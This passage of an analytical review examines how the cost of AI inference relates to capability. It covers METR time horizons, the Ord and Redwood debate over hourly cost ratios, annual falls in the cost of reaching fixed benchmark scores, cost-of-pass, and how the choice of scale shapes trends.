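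An overestimate would not affect the trend if it were the same for every model, but the largest overestimate is about seven times the smallest. The hourly costs Ord read near the end of the curves differ 27-fold, from $13 for Grok 4 to $350 for o3. Uneven overestimates and OpenAI prices that were several times too high could together explain most of this difference.

Ord's analysis still shows that pushing a single model towards its plateau gets steadily more expensive. The cap also matters in practice, because a company that wants the full measured horizon has to accept occasional expensive runs. But the chart does not establish that the typical hourly cost has risen over time.

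### How reliable is the 3% figure?

Successful runs are probably cheaper than average, because a model may solve the easier tasks of a given length and waste money on the others. If a task has a chance p of success per attempt, and successful and failed attempts cost c₁ and c₂ on average, the expected cost of one success is

c₁ + c₂ · (1 − p)/p

At the 50% horizon, a model fails once on average for each success, so the expected cost per success is the cost of one successful attempt plus one failed attempt. If a successful attempt costs 3% of the human cost, the total is 6% if failures cost the same and 33% if they cost ten times as much. The Redwood reply also repeated its analysis with failures included. The median ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

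The formula assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success, which is not true of tasks that a model fails every time. A company might instead try the model once and hire a person whenever it fails. If every attempt costs 3% of the human price and half succeed, the total is 53% of the cost of using people throughout, mostly because of wages for the failed half. That total leaves out the cost of checking which attempts failed.

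The reply's token prices are also approximate. METR's data combine the tokens a model read and wrote into one total, which the reply prices at the simple average of the input and output rates. Agents usually read far more than they write. If 90% of the tokens were input at $3 per million and the rest were output at $15 per million, the true average would be $4.20 per million instead of $9, before any discount for text the model had already processed. This would make the 3% figure too high, although the reply found the approximation reasonable on the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs.

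Some of the price errors affect the trend. The reply takes its prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, and the prices it uses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are twice Anthropic's. Using Anthropic's prices would halve this older model's cost ratio and slightly increase the trend's slope. Prices also include profit margins, which can change even when the computation a task needs does not.

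Scaffolds are another complication, because METR varies them between models and some use more tokens for the same work. The reply had no data with the scaffold held constant, but it argues that scaffolds would have to change costs by a large factor to affect the conclusion.

Few tasks also fall near any one horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks between one and four hours in the data behind METR's 2025 results. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the reply's main selection would contain four or five of them for a model with a two-hour horizon, and the model would fail some. The later suite has more tasks, but the median ratio for a single model still comes from a small sample.

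Suppose these errors hid a threefold rise in the cost ratio while horizons grew from five minutes to five hours. Costs would then have grown as roughly the 1.27th power of the horizon. If that continued until the horizon reached 167 hours, a month of work, the ratio would rise by another factor of 2.6, from 3% to about 8%. The claim that the ratio is flat would be wrong, but inference would still be cheap compared with wages.

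### A cap that grows with the task

Capping the cost ratio is different from capping the budget. At $120 an hour, the Redwood reply's limits allow the following spending:

| Task length | Cap at 1/32 of human cost | Cap at 1/4 of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3.75 | $30 |
| 8 hours | $30 | $240 |
| 40 hours | $150 | $1,200 |
| 167 hours | $626 | $5,010 |

If the affordable horizon doubles every three months, so does the spending allowed at that horizon, which grows 16-fold in a year. The reply therefore does not estimate the trend at fixed spending. With a constant cap of $10 per task and a cost of $3.60 per human hour, the median run would exceed the cap on tasks longer than about 2.8 hours. The horizon could grow well past that only if tokens became cheaper or models needed fewer of them.

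The reply is compatible with Ord's claim that the total cost of reaching the frontier is growing exponentially, because if the cost per hour of human work stays constant, total cost must grow as fast as the horizon. They differ on the cost per hour, and the reply has better evidence on that point.

The strictest cap also covers fewer models. It limits spending to 1/32 of human cost, or 3.1%, which is very close to the 3% median. If half of a model's successful runs near its horizon cost more than the limit, it has only about a 25% chance of succeeding within the limit on tasks of that length. Its affordable horizon must be shorter, or it may not have one at all. The reply confirms that tighter limits exclude some models, so the trend at 1/32 describes the cheaper ones. The matching doubling times show that these models have also improved quickly, but not that every frontier model would improve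 as quickly under the same limit.

The limits apply only after the fact, to runs in which the models were not told to save money. Ord's and Redwood's analyses therefore probably overstate the cost of using a model economically. METR (2026) also notes this limitation in a July review of ways to measure ability.

Ord commented on a draft of the Redwood reply. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord said that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher inference spending, since a benchmark that ignores cost may not show the problem. Ord expected an appreciable slowdown in AI progress in 2027 or later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) separately objects that Ord compared models that were state of the art when released, whereas the cost of reaching a given level falls quickly afterwards.

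### When do people become better value?

In July 2026, METR (2026) directly compared human and AI spending on an open-ended problem, but it still doesn't publish a series of costs alongside its time horizons. It says that leaving the budget open matters little if agents plateau at a small fraction of human cost, and matters more if they are still improving as their spending approaches that cost.

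METR compared AI agents with human workers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran six AI attempts, starting from a record of about 86 seconds, and compared the improvement at each level of spending with the improvement the same money would buy in human work. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people catch up with the agent.

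Across the six runs, METR estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At the upper end, $3,000 would pay a person for about 20 hours at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour and buy an improvement of about 1.2%. Above $3,000, human work gives a larger total improvement for the same money.

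The results do not contradict the 3% figure, because the tasks are very different. METR's usual tasks have a fixed passing standard, and a model can stop once it meets that standard. In the speedrun, agents and people can always try for a faster program, and human contributors had already found many of the improvements. A low cost ratio on tasks that models can finish is therefore weak evidence about how much extra spending would help on a problem like the speedrun.

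Inference was also a small part of the cost. The agents had constant access to four computers with specialised AI chips, and experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better scaffold would have wasted less on experiments but probably would not have found larger improvements. For this kind of research, a cost ratio based only on tokens would leave out most of the agent's spending.

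## How fast does the cost of reaching a fixed score fall?

The broadest recent studies find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Other estimates range from less than 2 to about 900. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counts as the cost and in how recently a model first reached the score.

### Fitting a fixed-score trend

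To measure a fixed-score trend, a researcher picks a benchmark score and records the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. A new model changes the series only if it undercuts every earlier model that reached the score. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost:

ln c(d) = a − k · d

Here c(d) is the lowest cost at date d, with d in years, and a and k come from the fit. The cost falls by a factor of e^k each year. It halves every 3.6 months if that factor is 10, and every two months if it is 64.

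In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks. One of its series starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test:

| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
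| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year, but the prices themselves fell almost 290-fold in the first 14 months and hardly at all in the next seven. An estimate based on only the first and latest prices would have been a factor of about 130 a year if made in May 2024 and about 26 if made in December.

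Across 21 combinations of benchmark and score, the factors range from 9 to 900. The cost of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell slowest. The fastest fall was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the fit uses four models released within seven months. Without the last of them, Phi 4, the fit gives a factor of about 30. The 900 is therefore close to meaningless as a forecast, and Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would persist.

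### Price per token and cost per task

The study tracks the price per token at an equal level of performance. A user pays for the whole task:

cost per task = p_in · n_in + p_out · n_out

where p_in and p_out are the prices of a token the model reads and a token it writes, and n_in and n_out are the numbers of each. Suppose one model charges $10 per million output tokens and writes 2,000 of them per question. Ignoring input, a question costs 2 cents. A reasoning model that charges $2 per million but writes 30,000 tokens costs 6 cents per question, three times as much, although its tokens are five times cheaper.

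The reverse happened on FrontierMath, where a model with more expensive tokens reached the same score for less money. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, at a high reasoning setting, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached the same score in December at a low setting with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 output token was nearly three times as expensive. At that pace, the tokens needed would fall 25-fold in a year and the cost about fivefold.

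Epoch AI's rough overall estimate was that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It considered its own 2025 study poor evidence on this rate, partly because the study did not account for reasoning models. Some of the savings come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning. Others come from training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

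Token prices fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a fixed score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by market tier and finds that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, which are factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These rates leave out most of the gain to buyers, because an economy model in 2026 can do far more than one from 2023. Sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model by much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the list prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Buyers gain mostly from better models that enter the market at similar prices.

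### Estimates based on whole tasks

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They collected archived token prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models' prices and performance, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their main method fits all scores at once:

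ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and t is time in years. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. This method uses far more data than tracking a single threshold, but it assumes that the cost of every score falls at the same rate.

The main results cover only models on the accuracy–cost frontier, so they exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. A factor below 1 would mean that costs rose.

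| Benchmark | Annual factor, frontier only | 90% interval | Data points | Annual factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 13 | 1.6 |

These figures are the basis for the paper's headline estimate that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is compatible with no fall. The paper also counts a model again each time its price changes, so the data points are not independent and the intervals are probably too narrow.

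Costs fell faster on two coding benchmarks. One of them, WeirdML, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it over five rounds. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, while the cheapest model to match its score in 2025 cost $0.0014, a 430-fold difference. When the trends for scores from 5% to 55% are combined, the cost of reaching a given score halves about every two months, or falls by a factor of 64 a year.

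The two-month halving time is a compromise between estimates from two types of regression. An ordinary fit treats the scatter around the line as error in the costs and gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a factor of 33 a year. Treating the scatter as error in the dates gives 1.7 months, or a factor of about 146 a year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the data cover little more than a year, and the halving times range from 2.4 months down to one month, or annual factors from about 31 to more than 3,000. That series is too short to show much more than that costs fell quickly.

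*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, for Epoch AI) gives the most extensive recent estimate. It finds that, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives factors of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games.

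The cost of reaching a particular score can fall much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye estimate that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop, or a factor of at least 80 a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* follows Artificial Analysis's index of nine evaluations and reports that one level of performance became 56 times cheaper between February and August 2026. The same article puts the typical fall over a full year at about 30-fold, so the change at a single level over half a year is a poor guide to the longer trend.

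### New scores get cheaper fastest

How long ago a score was first reached explains some of these differences. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a new score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly on a logarithmic scale, the cost falls about 350-fold over the two years. A forecaster who extended the initial rate would expect a 5,600-fold fall.

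Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors and better technology then erode. The first model to reach a score is also often a flagship built to do much more, so early buyers pay for ability that the test does not require. Small, specialised models that reach the same score come later.

Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern when they group models by their GPQA Diamond scores. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's data fit this pattern too. In its longest series, which covers nearly three years, the cost of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by a factor of about 12 a year. The 900-fold rate comes from a series of only seven months. An average rate taken mostly from new scores will therefore be too high for older ones.

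Costs also fall in steps, when a cheap model comes out, so the measured rate of decline depends on the start and end dates. Half of the 18-month fall in Zhu's quality-adjusted index of token prices happened in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Even the order of releases can affect a trend. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini together, but if o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the series for a 35% score on WeirdML would have begun with a huge one-day drop.

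### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Prices fall because hardware gets cheaper, profit margins shrink and new methods need less computation. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models, which any company can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, shrinking margins may explain the difference.

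For hardware, they use an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance falls by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.4. They attribute what remains of the open-weight trend to algorithms. The table applies this reasoning to their frontier results:

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
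| Competition (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The estimated factors for algorithms agree closely at about 3, but they are imprecise, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on OTIS Mock AIME. When the GPQA fit includes every open-weight model, the factor drops to 0.85, which would mean no progress. Frontier models are the right sample for a buyer who wants the lowest price, but that sample leaves out the models that failed to improve on the frontier.

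"Algorithms" is also a broad label here, covering better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of the model for each token. The split also assumes that open and closed models make technical progress at the same pace. If closed models improve faster, some of that progress counts as competition.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with an experimental measurement of energy efficiency, which found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. That is only about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports the direction of their estimate more than its size.

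### What may exaggerate the fall

A cheap model can reach a score partly because its developer trained it on similar questions, or on the test itself. Zhu shows how much this could matter by combining results from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate per model, then measuring how token prices changed at constant capability. In the main version of the analysis, prices fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7.

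Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on this scale. Zhu could check nine of them, and six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998) but reduced the annual factor from 1.7 to 1.4. In a version that ignores uncertainty in the capability estimates, the factor fell from 2.4 to 1.5.

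Zhu's factors are lower than those of the threshold studies mainly because they describe the average price across all models on sale and count tokens instead of tasks. Tracking the cheapest model above the top quarter of January 2025 capability, which is closer to a threshold study, gives a factor of 2.3, still well below 13. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from newer models needing fewer tokens. Zhu found no clear fall in the cost per completed task, but this is too little evidence to contradict the 13-fold estimate, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data.

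Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, and that very small models may never develop strong general abilities as agents. In its 2025 price study, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, is the cheapest model in 9 of the 21 series. Phi 4 scored as well as GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond at less than a fiftieth of the price per token, but that does not mean it can replace GPT-4o in other work.

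Subsidies could also make prices fall faster than costs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that part of the fall may come from AI companies charging less than they spend, with investors covering the large losses. A constant subsidy would not affect the slope. For a fivefold annual fall in costs to appear as a 13-fold fall in prices, companies that start out charging their full costs would have to charge 38% of them after one year and 15% after two. Subsidies could distort a short trend this way, but they cannot keep growing that fast for long. Companies that only host open-weight models have less reason to sell at a loss, and the cost of a given score on those models still fell by a factor of more than 4 a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Studies of list prices leave out discounts, which could bias the results in the other direction.

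Another reader pointed out that completing real work also requires retries, checking and a person's approval. Suppose a job costs $3 in inference and $3 in human checking. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper, in line with the benchmark trend, the user's total bill falls by less than half, from $6 to $3.23.

### Frontier models cost more to run

On the same three benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the highest-scoring model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. Both can happen because the best score changes. If last year's best score is now ten times cheaper to reach, but this year's best model costs three times as much to run as last year's did, then at today's prices the new best score costs 30 times as much to reach as the old one.

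The estimate for record-setting models is rough because it is based on seven data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. The direction of the trend is easier to trust than its rate, because developers have released larger models that reason for longer. In an extreme case in late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

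GPQA questions do not get longer from year to year, unlike the tasks at the edge of METR's time horizons, so a higher cost per question means more spending on the same work. The amounts can still be tiny compared with wages. At $120 an hour, the 30 cents that o3 needed per question would pay a person for nine seconds.

To estimate how much of the progress came with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues compared the trend in record scores with the trend at constant cost. Record scores rose 48% faster than scores at constant cost on GPQA Diamond, but only 14% faster on OTIS Mock AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified. On the latter two benchmarks, scores improved almost as fast without larger budgets.

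The mathematics result and Ord's finding that most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the same test came from longer reasoning can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Ord counted tokens and compared one pair of models, while Gundlach and colleagues measured costs in dollars over a year and a half. Models can write many more tokens without costing much more if the price per token falls at the same time.

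## Can the movement of the whole accuracy–cost curve be measured?

Changes in the score at constant spending and in the cost of a constant score are two measures of the same movement of an accuracy–cost curve. If next year's curve keeps this year's shape and only moves sideways, researchers can calculate either measure from the other. But real curves also seem to change slope, so measuring their movement requires results at several budgets and several dates, and few studies have both.

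### When one number is enough

Suppose a benchmark score s, in points, depends on the spending per task x and the date t in years:

s = a + b · log₁₀(x) + c · t

Here b is the gain in score from spending ten times as much, and c is the gain from a year of progress at the same spending. The score stays constant if log₁₀(x) falls by c/b each year, so the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 10^(c/b) a year. With b = 10 and c = 8, the score at fixed spending rises 8 points a year and the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 6.3, which is within the range of published estimates.

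If the spending of record-setting models triples each year, the record rises by 8 + 10 · log₁₀(3) = 12.8 points a year, of which 4.8 come from spending. Anyone who extends the line of records therefore assumes that spending will keep tripling. If spending stopped growing but models kept improving at the same rate, the record would rise only 8 points a year.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted an equation of this form, with the logit of the score on the left. For models on the accuracy–cost frontier of GPQA Diamond, b was 0.57 and c was 0.68. A score of 50% would rise to 64% with ten times the spending, or to 66% after a year at the same spending. When they left cost out of the equation, the yearly gain was 1.30 logits instead of 0.68, so nearly half of the rise in these models' scores was associated with higher spending.

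The equation also implies how fast cost falls, but that rate is uncertain. The paper doesn't state the base of its price logarithm, though the coefficients fit its other results only if the base is 10. With base 10, cost falls each year by a factor of 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16, whereas the paper's direct regression of cost on score gave a factor of 5.3. On OTIS Mock AIME, the two factors are 29 and 11.7. As in the two WeirdML fits, the result depends on which variable the regression treats as containing the error, and the true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

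This kind of fit needs models below the record as well as record-setters. Among record-setters, cost and date tend to rise together, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. When Gundlach and colleagues used only the five record-setters on OTIS Mock AIME, the coefficient on price was −1.5, which would imply that spending more lowers the score.

### When the curve also changes slope

Let the old curve be 20 + 10 · log₁₀(x) and the new one 22 + 15 · log₁₀(x), with x in dollars per task.

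| | Old curve | New curve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 | 20 | 22 | +2 points |
| Score at $100 | 40 | 52 | +12 points |
| Cost of a score of 30 | $10 | $3.41 | 2.9 times cheaper |
| Cost of a score of 50 | $1,000 | $74 | 13.6 times cheaper |

The curve has become steeper as well as shifted. The new model scores 2 points higher than the old one at $1 per task and 12 points higher at $100, but below 40 cents the old model scores higher. The factor by which cost has fallen also depends on the chosen score, growing tenfold for every 30 points. Describing the change therefore takes two numbers, such as the 2-point gain at $1 and the 5 extra points for each tenfold increase in spending.

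According to METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics, the cost of reaching one score is enough to rank models if each new model makes every score cheaper by the same factor. METR doubts that this holds, because new models seem to improve most at high spending. On GPQA Diamond, too, the cost of high scores fell much faster than the cost of low scores. Both would have fallen at the same rate if the curve had only shifted toward lower cost.

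The review suggests reporting the returns to spending directly. If a score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of spending, the natural measure is points per tenfold increase in spending, which is 10 for the old curve above and 15 for the new one. If the score follows a power law, as a time horizon may, elasticity is the natural measure. Using the wrong measure makes returns seem to change along the curve when they don't. The old curve's elasticity, for example, falls from 0.22 at $1 to 0.11 at $100, although each tenfold increase still adds 10 points. Estimating either measure requires running the same model at two or more budgets, and checking whether the line is straight requires at least three.

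Missing low-budget runs can make a shift look like a rotation. Suppose the new curve is 30 + 10 · log₁₀(x), a pure shift of the old one. The evaluator runs the new model only with a $100 budget and estimates its score at $1 by cutting those runs off early. This can understate how well the model would do under a real $1 cap, so the estimate might be 22 instead of 30. The new curve would then seem to rise 14 points per tenfold increase in budget instead of 10, almost as steeply as in the table. In its review, METR recommends telling agents their budget and how their work will be scored, but says nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

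### Scores that no earlier model reached

The newest scores may have no earlier cost to compare against. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8%. No earlier model had a known price for a score of 20%, so we can't calculate how many times cheaper that score became.

Dropping such scores from an average leaves out the kind of progress AISI found most consistently, solving tasks that earlier models could not solve at all. It is more informative to report a lower limit on the fall in cost. If the old model had still not reached a score after spending $1,000 per task and the new one reaches it for $74, the cost has fallen by a factor of more than 13.5.

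A newly reached score can also overstate the change. On Witness, a separate set of puzzles, Opus 5 only tied with two other models. Kaliaperumal suggests that Opus 5 had been trained on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, avoid missing prices by including people among the options. For a model m and a problem p,

v(m, p) = C / R

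where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, v is the expected cost of one correct answer. It is infinite when a model never succeeds. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest v among all available models and a qualified human expert, whom the paper assumes to be almost always right. It is therefore always finite, and researchers can average it over a whole benchmark.

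Calculating it requires repeated attempts at every problem, token counts, prices and an estimate of what an expert would charge. Erol and colleagues calculated it for ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. They fitted the cost to an exponential decline towards a floor. The cost above that floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024, a harder competition. On simple arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost typically dropped sharply with the first models and then levelled off.

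They also removed one family of models at a time to see how much each contributed. Including reasoning models lowered the final frontier cost by 81% on AIME 2024, while including the cheap, lightweight models lowered it by only 0.2%. On two-digit addition, including the lightweight models lowered it by 93.5%, and including the reasoning models made no difference.

Problems that no model solves can dominate the average cost-of-pass. Suppose an expert charges $15 per problem, and the best model solves 60% of a benchmark's problems at 10 cents each and never solves the rest. The average is $6.06, almost all of it the expert's fee for the unsolved problems. If the next model solves the same problems for a cent each, the average falls only to $6.01. If it instead solves 80% of the problems at 20 cents each, the average falls to $3.16, although every solved problem costs twice as much. On difficult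 benchmarks, cost-of-pass therefore mostly measures how many problems models can solve, weighted by an assumed human wage.

Cost-of-pass also favours cheap attempts. Asking a model three times and taking the majority answer triples the cost, so it lowers v only if it more than triples the chance of success, which is impossible if the model already succeeds more than a third of the time. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting brought no savings on any of their six benchmarks. A user who needs a 90% success rate and can't tell which answers are wrong may still want to pay for majority voting.

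An average cost per success can also hide how expensive the last successes are. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra. Successes in the third hour of a run cost about $708 each, compared with $90 in the first hour.

Small samples distort the measure in both directions. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, which would make its estimated cost-of-pass infinite. Taking the lowest of many noisy estimates makes the cost look too low, because it favours models that got lucky.

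### The frontier across models

The accuracy–cost frontier is the best score that any available model reaches at each level of spending, so measuring it doesn't require a human wage. To draw it well, evaluators have to run each model at several settings. Kaliaperumal used 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort from the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Six combinations were off the frontier, including every setting of Terra, the middle model. With one setting per model, the frontier would have had at most three points instead of nine.

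The frontier can also move differently from the typical model's position. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of 150 questions about analog circuits, finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply. But for any one question, the typical cost of a fully correct answer has risen since 2025, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Someone who always picks the cheapest adequate model therefore benefits much more than someone who picks a typical new one.

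The frontier also depends on the passing standard. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Kimi K3 is on the frontier if a task counts as solved at 95% of full marks, but not if only a perfect result counts. Users may also care about more than cost. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) draws a frontier over score, speed and cost. It separately finds that the lowest cost per subtask, whatever the overall score, halved every 23 days. If that continued for a year, the cost would fall about 50,000-fold, so the trend is unlikely to last long.

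Changes in what is for sale also complicate the measurement. Erol and colleagues never remove a model from their frontier, so the cost can only fall, even though companies do withdraw models. Gundlach and colleagues found that some prices rose when cheap hosts stopped offering an old model. They left out these increases because the technology had not got worse. That is sensible for measuring technical progress, but a customer who still needed the old model had to pay more.

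Even the source of the prices can change the result. When Zhu switched from archived web pages to live data in August 2026, 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared and 233 of August's 242 were new. Zhu excluded that month. Including it would have raised the measured annual fall in quality-adjusted token prices from 40% to 52%.

### Curves fitted at several dates

Zhu's study is one of the few that let the slope change over time. It refits the relationship between token price and capability in each of 18 overlapping 13-month windows. In the first window, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much per token. In the last, about a year and a half later, it cost 1.9 times as much. The relative price of more capable models had therefore fallen by almost half, which means the curve rotated. The change is smaller, from 2.2 to 1.6 times, in the version that allows for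 uncertainty about capability. However, the fitted line describes the average model on sale, not the frontier.

Du tracks a frontier using the Malmquist index from production economics. The index splits the change in quality per dollar into two factors, one for how far the frontier moved and one for whether models caught up with it or fell behind.

| Period | Frontier shift | Catching up | Product |
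|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Early 2024 to late 2024 | 4.1 | 0.99 | 4.1 |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The last row suggests that the frontier did not move in 2025, when other studies found that the cost of a fixed score was falling several-fold a year. The method probably explains much of the conflict. It assumes constant returns to scale, so a model at ten times the price should have ten times the quality score. Expensive models can't meet that standard on a scale that ends at 100. In Du's data for March 2026, only 2 of 318 models were on the frontier, both priced at one cent per million tokens. A frontier set by the cheapest tokens hardly moves when a better model appears at a higher price. Like Zhu, Du uses token prices, which don't capture savings from shorter answers.

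In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit boundaries with a more robust method, quantile regression. It finds a curve that a chosen large share of models fall below, so one lucky result has little influence. They fitted S-shaped boundaries for six benchmarks to earlier generations of models, then checked what share of later models fell below them. On four benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of the expected share, while in mathematics the boundary kept advancing. Their horizontal axis is the computation used to train a model, so the results don't directly apply to inference spending. The same test would work with cost per task instead, if enough models were run at several budgets.

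The GPQA Diamond comparison by score range comes closest to what a forecaster needs. But it covers only one benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues could not get a good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where the price dropped suddenly.

### Does the result depend on the scale of the score?

The scale used to plot success can affect whether a curve seems to rotate. Suppose an old model gets 20% of answers wrong at $1 and 2% wrong at $100, while a new one gets 10% and 1% wrong at the same budgets. On a plot of accuracy, the new model is 10 points higher at $1 but only 1 point higher at $100, so the curves seem to converge. On a logarithmic plot of error rates, the curves are parallel because the new model halves the error rate at both budgets.

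*Razavi-Bench* gives a real example. Along its frontier, a score of about 88% costs just under $3 for all 150 answers, about 95% costs $8, and the top score of about 98.5% costs roughly $28. Each extra dollar buys far fewer points at higher scores, but the error rate drops from about 12% to 5% to 1.5%, falling at each step by nearly the same factor as spending rises. Someone who has to pay for every mistake therefore gets a similar relative reduction in errors each time.

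In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for the gap between developers who can afford rapidly growing amounts of computation and those who can't. If performance has an upper limit, as accuracy does, the gap eventually closes even if one side's computation grows exponentially faster. If performance has no limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. The number of "nines" of reliability, log₁₀(1/error), grows faster than that, so the gap doesn't close on this scale.

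They apply the argument to inference budgets as well. When a model can make k attempts and a program checks the answers, the success rate often follows

ln(success rate) ≈ −A · k^(−B)

with A and B positive. If both are 0.5, 100 attempts give 95.1% and 10,000 give 99.5%. Suppose the smaller budget later grows 100-fold and the larger one 10,000-fold. The success rates become 99.5% and 99.995%, and the gap shrinks from 4.4 points to half a point. The ratio of the error rates, though, grows from 10 to 100.

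Time horizons change the scale in a similar way. If a task consists of n independent steps, each with an error probability of ε, a model succeeds half the time when n is about 0.69/ε. Cutting the error per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate per step by half a percentage point, but doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time. When Fogelson and colleagues plot one stylised trend on both scales, the lead of frontier models over cheaper ones keeps growing when measured as a time horizon in hours, but eventually disappears when measured as the success rate on a four-minute task.

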